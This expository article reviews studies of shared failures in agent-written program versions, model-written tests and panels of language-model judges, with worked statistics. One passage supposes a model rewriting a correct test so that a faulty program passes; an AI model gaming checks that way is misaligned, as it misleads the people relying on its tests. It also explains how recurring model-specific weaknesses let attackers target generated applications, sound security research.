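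As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. In the other 21 attempts, twelve agents never delivered the required file, five programs crashed and four gave a wrong answer. The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Ron and colleagues defined a failure as Knight and Leveson had, but used their own reference program, written in Python, which had passed 82 unit tests. Like the gold version of 1986, it could have shared a mistake with the programs it was used to check.

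Twenty-seven of the 48 versions never failed, including every admitted program from OpenAI's Codex agent. The average version failed on 387 inputs, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. One Python program produced 10,469 failures, more than half of the total.

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs. Had they failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.36, so luck can't explain the gap (*z* = 29.20). The agents' programs were not more independent than the students' programs in 1986, even though the excess is only 3.7-fold, against tenfold then. The count treats an input as one coincident failure whether two versions fail on it or eighteen.

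### The same 419 inputs

Within each language, Ron and colleagues counted exactly 419 coincident failures. They don't say whether these were the same inputs in all three languages, but their other figures settle it. All three sets of 419 lie within the 429, so any two of them share at least 419 + 419 − 429 = 409 inputs. The following arrangement fits the rest of the published counts:

| Versions | Language | Inputs on which each failed |
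|---|---|---|
| 27 | all three | none |
| 16 | 8 Rust, 4 Pascal, 4 Python | the 419 |
| 1 | Pascal | the 419 and about 550 others |
| 1 | Python | the 419 and 10,050 others |
| 1 | Python | about 435, none of them shared |
| 2 | 1 Pascal, 1 Python | the same 10 |

Majority votes provide a check. A vote of three versions fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of the three come from the 18 versions that fail there. The number of such triples is

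(18 × 17 / 2) × 30 + (18 × 17 × 16 / 6) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406.

Another 46 triples contain both programs that share ten failures. That leaves 17,296 − 5,406 − 46 = 11,844 triples that never fail. The average triple fails (5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99 times. Both results match the published figures exactly. Shape of Code gives slightly higher counts for the three languages (426, 424 and 424), but the difference is too small to matter here.

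Writing the programs in different languages did little to stop them from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 different-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed.

Averaged over all possible pairs, two versions failed together on about 57 inputs in a million; if their failures were independent, the figure would be 0.1. When one version failed on an input, a second also failed about 15% of the time, compared with about 2% in Knight and Leveson's data. The agents wrote more reliable programs than the students, but comparing two of the agents' programs would reveal a smaller share of their remaining failures.

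### The wrong circle

Two of the fifteen conditions in the specification, numbers 9 and 14, caused most of the failures. Condition 9 is met when three radar points, spaced a set distance apart in the list, cannot all fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 combines two tests of this kind. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the three points, but many programs computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three.

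The smallest circle that contains a triangle is its circumcircle if no angle exceeds 90 degrees. If an angle does, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

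This explanation does not show why the Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14, since condition 2 applies the same test to three consecutive points. Perhaps other points usually mask the mistake in condition 2, because that condition is true as soon as any three consecutive points fail to fit.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems to blame the specification too much for the circle error, which is an ordinary mistake in geometry, but it fits another fault better. The specification lets a programmer measure an angle on either side of its vertex. The two measurements are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when the program compares numbers to six digits. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used one side and the reference program used the other, so these "failures" arguably result from a second legitimate reading of the specification.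 Four of Knight and Leveson's students had also made errors with six-digit comparison near 180 degrees.

### What voting gained

Majority votes of three agent-written versions failed 131 times on average, about a third as often as the average single version. For the students' programs, voting had reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the agents' versions had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed about 0.3 times in a million inputs.

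Voting removed practically all of the unshared failures but few of the shared ones. Of the average version's 387 failures, about 230 were outside the 419 shared inputs and 157 were on them. Voting reduced the 157 only to 131. On average, a randomly chosen version has a 38% chance of failing on any given shared input, and a random triple still has a 31% chance. No triple failed more than 419 times, so voting protected well against the one very bad program.

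Differential testing would have done better than majority voting with the same programs. In 4,590 of the 5,406 triples whose vote is wrong on the 419 inputs, the third version is right, so a comparison reports a difference. All three versions fail on those inputs in only 816 triples, about 5% of the total. A comparison would probably miss these failures, because the same mistake flips the same true-or-false value in each version. With five versions, the chance that all of them fail falls to 0.5%.

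Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The average improvement is real, but it comes from one small program, with one attempt per combination of agent, model and language. They also acknowledge that the models' training data overlap.

### A wider test with 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks, though with weaker models. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five samples for each combination. Most of the models were small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The study excluded problems that earlier generated programs had mostly solved or mostly failed, so its results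 give little evidence about very easy or very hard tasks.

Each problem had ten ordinary tests and, on average, about 21 tests of edge cases such as the largest permitted input. After discarding the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, Nogueira and colleagues measured how far the failures of each pair overlapped. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, and their failures fall on the tests at random, the expected number of shared failures is

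*E* = *F*₁*F*₂ / *T*.

With *O* shared failures observed, the score for the pair is

*Z* = (*O* − *E*) / √*V*, where *V* = *F*₁*F*₂(*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂) / (*T*²(*T* − 1)).

Suppose two programs fail the same three of ten tests. Then *E* = 0.9, *V* = 0.49 and *Z* = 3.0. The score is crude with so few tests. Two programs that fail only one test, and the same one, also get 3.0, although chance would produce that match one time in ten and the match on three tests only one time in 120.

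The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. In the average problem, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary tests, and 71.8% did on edge cases.

These percentages depend on the assumption that every test is equally likely to make a program fail. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, uneven difficulty alone would raise the percentages, even if the programs shared no mistakes. The same objection applies to Knight and Leveson's *z*. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this problem and scored edge cases separately to reduce it, but tests within each group still differ in difficulty.

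The objection affects how we explain the overlap but not how we estimate what a comparison misses, because a shared failure is just as hard to detect whether it comes from a common mistake or a hard test. Test difficulty also does not easily explain why two programs from the same model scored higher than two from different models, by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases, since all of them faced the same tests.

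### How much of the possible gain voting achieved

Nogueira and colleagues also compared the actual benefit of voting with the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. Suppose one of three programs is fully correct and each of the other two fails 3 of 30 tests. A program picked at random has a one-in-three chance of being fully correct. If the two faulty programs fail independently, both fail a given test with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the vote passes all 30 tests with probability 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74. The possible gain from voting is therefore 0.74 − 0.33 = 0.41.

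If the two programs fail different tests, the vote is always right and the actual gain from voting is 0.67. If they share even one failure, the vote is wrong on that test, so it counts as incorrect overall and the gain is −0.33. *Redundancy effectiveness* is the sum of the actual gains over many groups of programs, divided by the sum of the possible gains. Like *Z*, it assumes equally difficult tests, so uneven difficulty lowers it.

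| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness with 3 | Effectiveness with 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and rewording the prompt hardly mattered. The absolute benefit was small, with the share of fully correct results rising from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The best combination of two models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The best model's programs therefore did at least as well alone, whereas Hatton had argued that three ordinary programs beat one good one.

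The researchers also read about 650 partly correct programs for fifteen of the problems. For one problem, which asks whether values on a grid are connected, the 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of its layout. Programs with the same kind of fault often failed on different inputs, which helps a tester because their outputs disagree. Brilliant and colleagues, in contrast, had found students' programs that failed on the same inputs despite having different faults.

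On other problems, the failures overlapped almost completely. In one, 254 programs repeated a step, sometimes a very large number of times, where a single formula would do, and all of them ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs. A time limit catches such failures without comparing programs.

### Choosing the program that most others agree with

Repeated sampling gives a programmer many candidate programs but no way to tell which is correct. A method by He and colleagues chooses a program from the larger of two clusters of programs that behave similarly. They report gains of 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points over a single attempt on contest problems. The method uses no additional model to judge the candidates, which reduces the computation needed.

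Choosing by agreement can favour a correct program even when most candidates are wrong. All correct programs behave alike on valid inputs, while wrong ones may each behave differently, so the correct ones can form the largest group without being a majority. This advantage disappears when wrong programs fail identically. If a model misreads a task in the same way in half of its attempts and gets it right in a third, drawing more samples makes it more likely that a wrong program is chosen.

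This may partly explain why the gains level off. With GPT-4.1 nano, one attempt solved 47.4% of the problems, and choosing among 4, 8 and 18 candidates solved 51.9%, 53.8% and 54.4%. The choice of inputs may also limit the method. He and colleagues generate them by exploring the branches of one candidate program, and if that program lacks a check, there is no corresponding branch to explore.

In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) warn of a "popularity trap", in which selecting programs by agreement favours common but wrong ones. They had ten models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, each write ten candidate solutions per task. From these 100 candidates they chose ten by various rules, and they counted a task as solved if at least one of the ten passed its tests. Two of their three benchmarks consist of Java functions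 to repair, and the third consists of contest problems.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best single model | Ten most similar candidates | First candidate from each model | Ten varied candidates | Any of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Java | 164 | 122 | 69 | 123 | 127 | 141 |
| Defects4J | 525 | 112 | 25 | 97 | 164 | 205 |
| LiveCodeBench | 454 | 155 | 103 | 169 | 160 | 185 |

The results for the most similar candidates are strikingly bad, but they don't measure how often a majority of programs behaves wrongly. Similarity was scored on program text, using CodeBLEU, whereas He and colleagues compare what the programs do. The scoring also favours variety, because one successful candidate is enough and ten near-copies amount to little more than one guess. Even simply taking one candidate from each model, which ignores agreement, did far better.

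The table shows that correct programs were often among the candidates but uncommon. On Defects4J, the ten models together could repair 205 functions, 83% more than the best single model. Semantic triangulation, another selection method, tries to avoid selecting common mistakes by also checking candidates against solutions to a related problem.

### The same weaknesses from different models

Security checks are a likely place for shared omissions, because the person asking for a program often doesn't mention them. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) used identical prompts to ask ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for three Python scripts that an office worker might want: one to collect product prices from a web page, one to send templated emails and one to sort files into folders. Of the 17 kinds of weakness found in the nine scripts,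 nine appeared in code from all three assistants and 14 in code from at least two. All three email scripts, for instance, let the contents of the recipient list interfere with the template.

Comparing the three email scripts on a malicious recipient list might reveal nothing, since all of them accept it. But the study is very small, and the assistants are not fully separate, because Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Claude Code, another AI tool, reviewed the scripts and could list at most five problems in each. It reported the maximum, 45 in total, so the similar totals for the three assistants partly reflect this limit.

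*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found a similar overlap among eight models on a security benchmark. Combining each model's ten most frequent types of weakness gave only 11 distinct types. With no overlap there would have been 80, but the benchmark's tasks limit which weaknesses can occur, so the realistic maximum was much lower. Two programs with the same type of weakness also don't necessarily fail on the same input.

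Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined 86,726 programs that seven models wrote in four compiled languages and found that the code often lacked basic input validation or memory-safety checks. They selected programs that had failed to compile or failed while running, so the sample can't show how common these omissions are in generated code that works.

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, studied weaknesses that recur across programs written by the same model. They had six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, generate 1,050 programs, mostly web applications, and ran two security scanners on the code. For each model, they built a table linking visible features, such as a login form or a file upload, to the weaknesses the scanners usually found in the code behind them.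 They then used the table to predict weaknesses in other applications by that model.

When the researchers left the target's category, such as online shops, out of the table, the predictions still included at least one weakness that the scanner found in up to 86% of applications on average. This measure is easy to meet, since the table predicted several weaknesses for each application and a scanner finding isn't always exploitable. The weaknesses also recurred when the researchers reworded the prompt.

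An attacker who can't read an application's source code but knows which model wrote it can use that model to generate similar programs, look for attacks that work on them and try those attacks on the application. The attacker couldn't get a thousand more programs with the same habits from a team of human programmers. If a system runs several versions written by the same model, an attack that works on one is more likely to work on the others.

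### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

A programmer can ask the model for tests instead of a second program. Each test contains an input and the model's expected output, so the test suite works like a partial second version. If the model has already misinterpreted the task, it may write the same wrong answer into the test.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured this in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), using five models and three sets of Python tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task. Of the programs that gave wrong outputs, the researchers kept the one that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests, which made the faults hard to find. The same model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation or in a new one that contained only the task description.

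Tests that the models wrote after seeing the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected 25%. All five models did worse when they had seen the program. Providing the description along with the program raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not remove the disadvantage.

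Neither the number of tests nor their *coverage*, the share of the program's lines they execute, explains the difference. Coverage was above 95% in nearly every case. A test triggers a fault when the faulty program and the reference program give different outputs on its input. The tests that detected the most faults often triggered the fewest, so many of the other tests triggered a fault but expected the wrong output. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise reports that coverage is a useful guide to bug detection when a model writes tests from correct code, but is less informative when the code is faulty.

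The model couldn't see the faulty program when it wrote tests in a new conversation, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues can't tell how many were missed because the model misunderstood the task in both the program and the tests, and how many were hard to trigger. Having a different model write the tests would help separate the two causes.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, kept the program hidden from the tester throughout. Two Claude models wrote short functions from brief descriptions, and 30 of the 48 results were faulty. A model then wrote the same number of tests in each of several ways:

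| What the tester received | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|
| The brief description | 0 of 30 |
| The description, with instructions to plan the tests first | 2 of 30 |
| The description, with instructions to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 of 30 |
| The description and the full rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The description and the full rules as a list | 30 of 30 |

The comparison somewhat favours tests based on the full rules, because the programmer never received those rules, and a tester who knows a hidden rule will naturally find programs that break it. Haeri and Ghelichi partly addressed this objection by adding six tasks whose rules come from published standards, such as the checksum for book numbers. On those tasks, tests based on the rules caught every fault, while the edge-case tests caught 32%. Even eight separately written sets of edge-case tests combined caught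 far fewer faults than the rule-based tests, so the sets evidently missed many of the same cases.

Separately written tests could also share a wrong expectation. For a function that converts a positive whole number into spreadsheet column letters, three such sets of tests all checked that 0 produced an error, although the rules didn't require one and the reference program returned an empty string. A repair loop that relied on these tests would have changed a correct program. In a more elaborate procedure that revised the program and its tests together, the model could also rewrite a correct test to match a faulty program.

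## Language models that check each other's answers

Developers also use language models as judges, for example to decide which of two answers is better, whether a code change contains a bug, or whether a reported vulnerability is real. Because any single model makes mistakes, developers often ask several models the same question and take the majority verdict, just as N-version programming takes the majority output of several programs. They treat agreement among the models as confirmation.

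Comparing models' answers works less well when the answers are verdicts, because there are so few possible verdicts. Two models that can answer only "vulnerable" or "safe" always agree when both are wrong.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview people from the same neighbourhood, who tend to answer alike. Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* gives a correction that researchers now apply to panels of models.

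Write 1 when a judge gets an item wrong and 0 when it gets the item right. Let *v* be the variance of this number for one judge, and assume it is about the same for all of them. Let φ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The share of *k* judges that are wrong then varies from item to item with variance

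(*v*/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

For *n* independent judges, the variance would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average φ of 0.391 among nine judges, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number of votes approaches 1/φ, here about 2.6, as the panel grows. Five judges already provide 1.96.

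These judges were wrong on about 32% of items on average. If two judges erred independently, both would be wrong on about 11% of items, but with the measured correlation of 0.391, both are wrong on about 19%. When one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong nearly 60% of the time.

Other panels have similar numbers of effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes automatic product labelling for online shops, reports about 2.6 from 21 judge configurations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.51 from ten judges, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports about 2.0 to 2.2 from 32.

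The effective number describes an average over all items, so it can look reassuring when failures are rare. In the earlier example with one hard input in a hundred, φ is only 0.08, and nine programs would count as 5.5 votes. Yet any two fail together 81 times as often as independent programs would. Finding out how often a panel is unanimously wrong requires counting those cases directly.

### A thousand items and nine judges

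Kohli's judges were language models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, they classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "The man is asleep" contradicts "A man is playing a guitar". A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

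The published percentages are detailed enough to recover how often the majority was right for different splits of the vote:

| Verdicts of the nine judges | Items | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 319 | 290 | 29 |
| Eight against one | 178 | 140 | 38 |
| More divided | 503 | 290 | 213 |

Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.98% expected if the judges had been independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected under independence. They all chose the same wrong label on only 29 of these. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels, so comparing their answers would have revealed a disagreement even though none was correct.

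Some of the panel's 51 errors are debatable. Thirty-six of them come from the one-third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer. If 40% of people agree with the panel and 45% disagree, calling its answer wrong is too strong.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. On two more sets of sentence pairs and a test of choosing the better of two answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Statistical methods that give more weight to reliable judges hardly changed this, even when the weights were set using the right answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering slightly lowered both the effective number, to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%.

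### Hard for people and hard for models

Judges, like programs, can fail together just because some cases are harder than others. Kohli tried to separate this effect from other dependence, measuring difficulty by how much the hundred people disagreed.

One test sorted the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much humans disagreed about them, and shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This kept each judge's error rate in each group but removed any other connection between the judges' errors. The average correlation between judges' errors (φ) fell from 0.391 to 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came near 0.391.

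A second calculation simulated nine judges that mixed up the three labels as often as the real judges did at each level of difficulty, but made their errors independently. Their majority vote was right on about 94% of items, 22 percentage points above the real panel. Allowing for difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between independent voting and the real result. Using ten levels of difficulty instead of three raised that share to 13.5%.

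These tests show that human disagreement accounts for little of the overlap. They can't exclude difficulty altogether, because an item may be easy for people and hard for language models. If the judges are separate draws from one population, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, all of their correlation comes from variation in the difficulty function θ:

φ = Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ])).

Nine judges are too few to estimate θ for each item, but the study does show that models fail together even where most people agree. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

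### Choosing the same wrong answer

A correlation between errors counts all coincident failures, including those where the wrong answers differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often the wrong answers match. They used two large collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and, for each pair of models, looked only at the questions both got wrong.

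| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, since question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. It is more troubling that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they are more accurate. According to the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but when two of them are both wrong, comparing their answers is less likely to reveal it.

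Part of this pattern could have harmless causes. Accurate models fail mainly on the questions with the most plausible wrong options. Errors in the answer key would also contribute, because the best models would all choose the right answer and the benchmark would count it as a shared error.

The same overlap distorts scores when one model marks another's work. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key. A weaker model gets 70 of those 80 right. It also misses all 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, but on 12 of them it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, so it scores 82 instead of 70. A perfect model would score only 80, because its answers would differ from the judge's on the other 20. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation on HELM for models less accurate than the judge, and it was greatest for models from the judge's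 own company.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. When models failed on a question, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. The 87% is probably not comparable with the 60% on HELM. If that figure is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, it will always exceed the agreement between pairs, and it is 100% whenever only one model fails.

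A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On 300 of the 305 questions, at least one model was right, but the correct answer was often in the minority.

Some of the hardest questions were unfair. Two asked about a government resolution that the models had not been given, and another depended on a court ruling issued after the models were trained. One included an answer that read "thirty percent (10%)". Models that fail on such questions all lack the same document or receive the same faulty text, like programmers working from the same flawed specification, so no choice of models would remove these failures.

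### Where the shared errors come from

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists several reasons why models from different companies may fail alike. Their developers train them on overlapping collections of public text and measure progress with the same tests. Some start from the same base model or use *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) adds that developers tune their models with human feedback in similar ways and that the models have similar architectures.

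Models with a common origin can be more likely to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same base architecture on Hugging Face's leaderboard gave the same wrong answer 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after controlling for company, size and accuracy. On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two, but agreement that close is hard to explain without one. Models from different companies may therefore share an origin, just as products with different names may share code.

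But common origin can't be the whole explanation. In Kohli's panel, the errors of two models from the same company correlated at about 0.44, while those of models from different companies correlated at 0.39 on average. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. *SynthAVE* reports a wider gap, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* concludes that neither model family, prompt style nor random training seed simply explains the shared errors.

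Manrique and colleagues grouped their models by how often they chose the same option and found that the groups reflected the models' ability rather than which company made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. High accuracy explains part of this pattern, because two models that are right on 90.5% and 86.9% of the questions must agree on at least 77% of them. The results on HELM are better evidence that ability matters, because they exclude questions that either model answered correctly.

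Spiro provides a hint that training text matters. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events from a public forecasting site, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This number can't be put into the formula for votes and compared with the others, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always answer 50% would have a correlation of 1 without having influenced each other. The models also overestimated probabilities on largely the same subjects as human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed, which would make sense if the models had learned these biases from human writing. However, the comparison covers only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared in the questions resolved after ChatGPT's release.

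This evidence doesn't separate the effect of training text from that of tuning or architecture. That would require pairs of models that differ in only one respect, such as two with the same architecture and tuning but no training text in common. Companies have little reason to train such models, and outsiders usually can't see how existing ones were built.

### Predicting shared errors from ordinary text

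A team choosing models for a panel may not need to know the cause if it can measure the similarity. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this with file compression. A compressor shortens a text by exploiting patterns that recur in it. If two texts have many patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. With *C*(*x*) for the compressed length of text *x*, the distance between two texts is

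(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)),

where *xy* is one text followed by the other. If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, their distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. It would be near 0 for identical texts and near 1 for texts with no patterns in common.

Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured the distances between the answers. Two answers can differ just because one contains more exclamation marks or capital letters. To remove this effect, they scrambled the order of the bytes in every answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled texts did not predict.

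They then gave the models ten unrelated sets of questions with definite answers and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. They based the level expected by chance on how often the other 36 models agreed on wrong answers to the same questions. This is a fairer baseline than random picking because a tempting wrong option does not by itself count as similarity between the pair.

Pairs of models whose ordinary writing was further apart, as measured by compression, gave the same wrong answer less often. The rank correlation was −0.216 after controlling for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten sets of questions. Agreement above chance was 0.167 for the closest pairs and 0.086 for the most distant, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Similarity of meaning, the more obvious measure, did not predict shared errors when used without the compression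 measure.

The relationship is weak. Most of the variation between pairs remains unexplained, and even the most distant pairs agreed more than expected by chance. It also depends on the scrambling step, since the uncorrected distance was weakly associated with more shared errors rather than fewer. Still, a team can compute the measure from text the models have already produced, without knowing the right answers. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel of distant models makes better decisions.

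### Why use a panel at all

The comparison with the best judge is harsh, because nobody knows which judge is best until somebody has marked the answers. Anyone who picks a model without such a test should expect average performance. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items and its average member on 67.5%. The 15 models tested on Colombian law averaged 74.6%, while the vote scored 84.3% and beat 11 of them. The best judge can also change with the task. Qwen3-32B came first on one of Kohli's sets of sentence pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another.

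A panel sometimes beats its best member, as the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did, although they were worth fewer than three independent votes. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the median score of three or four judges did not clearly beat the best judge on any of seven sets of items. In 83 cases, Jev, a cheaper kind of judging model, was confident and wrong according to the human label, and the median of three language models matched Jev's answer in 82 of them. When the answers of such different judges all differ from the label, someone should also check the label.

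Disagreement among models is a more dependable signal than agreement. In Kohli's main test, the majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items, and at least one judge dissented on 251 of those. A person who reviewed every divided verdict would therefore have seen 90% of the panel's mistakes, but would have had to review 681 items. Ignoring lone dissenters would have reduced that number to 503 but let 38 more mistakes through. On questions about Colombian law, at least one model dissented on at least 43 of the vote's 48 mistakes, but the models disagreed on at least 205 of the 305 questions.

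The size of the majority is useful for deciding where to spend further effort. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced one vote in panels that judged code with the result of running tests. Changing one vote can reverse a decision only if the majority had a margin of one, such as five to four. On those decisions, the replacement raised accuracy by 10 to 23 percentage points. The effective number of votes barely changed, so judging by that number alone would have made the tests seem useless. Replacing one vote cannot correct a unanimous mistake, however good the tests are. To correct one, the test result has to be able to overrule the panel.

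### Reviewing code for security flaws

Most of these results come from multiple-choice questions and similar tasks, and Kohli warns that correlations may differ in code review. Researchers have published few direct measurements of how often models miss the same bug.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides one of the clearest examples. The study used 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. In one pair of reviews, Claude, without access to the earlier conversation, found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85. Both missed the other 65, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses (φ) was about 0.31, somewhat below the average in Kohli's panel but of the same order.

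Two reviews by Claude found only 64 errors between them, so adding the second model helped. It is less clear that the benefit came from using a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the gap was small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better on its own than Claude. The counts are rough. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by line numbers and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Results also varied between runs, with Claude's three runs finding 56, 37 and 29 errors.

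Other studies point the same way without measuring the overlap as precisely:

| Study | Models | Shared result |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* | 5 | none found anything in 19 of 150 code changes with known bugs |
| *QuiLL* (2025) | several | largely the same known vulnerabilities detected, some explained correctly by none |
| Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* | 6 | all reported flaws in some harmless C code |

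Dahiya and colleagues work for a company that develops its own security models, one of which passed the harmless code, so they had an interest in this result. Kumar and colleagues also found that four of the five models missed every bug that only made a program slow. They attributed this to the models reviewing a list of changed lines, which doesn't show how much data the program will handle. Adding more models that read the same lines would not help, but changing what each model reads might. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) reports that models given the source text, a tree of its grammar or a map of its possible execution paths made partly different mistakes.

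There is also evidence that models complement each other. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three models on vulnerabilities that Airbnb had found and fixed in its own code. GPT-5.5 found the most when the models were shown the change that introduced each flaw (57% of 40), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most when they had to search the whole codebase (69% of 49). One company's models were better at working out how an attacker could exploit a suspicious piece of code, and the other's explored more files. Models that write code also complement each other to some extent. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), at least one of six models completed 198 of 450 tasks securely, compared with 113 for the best single model, but none completed the other 252 securely.

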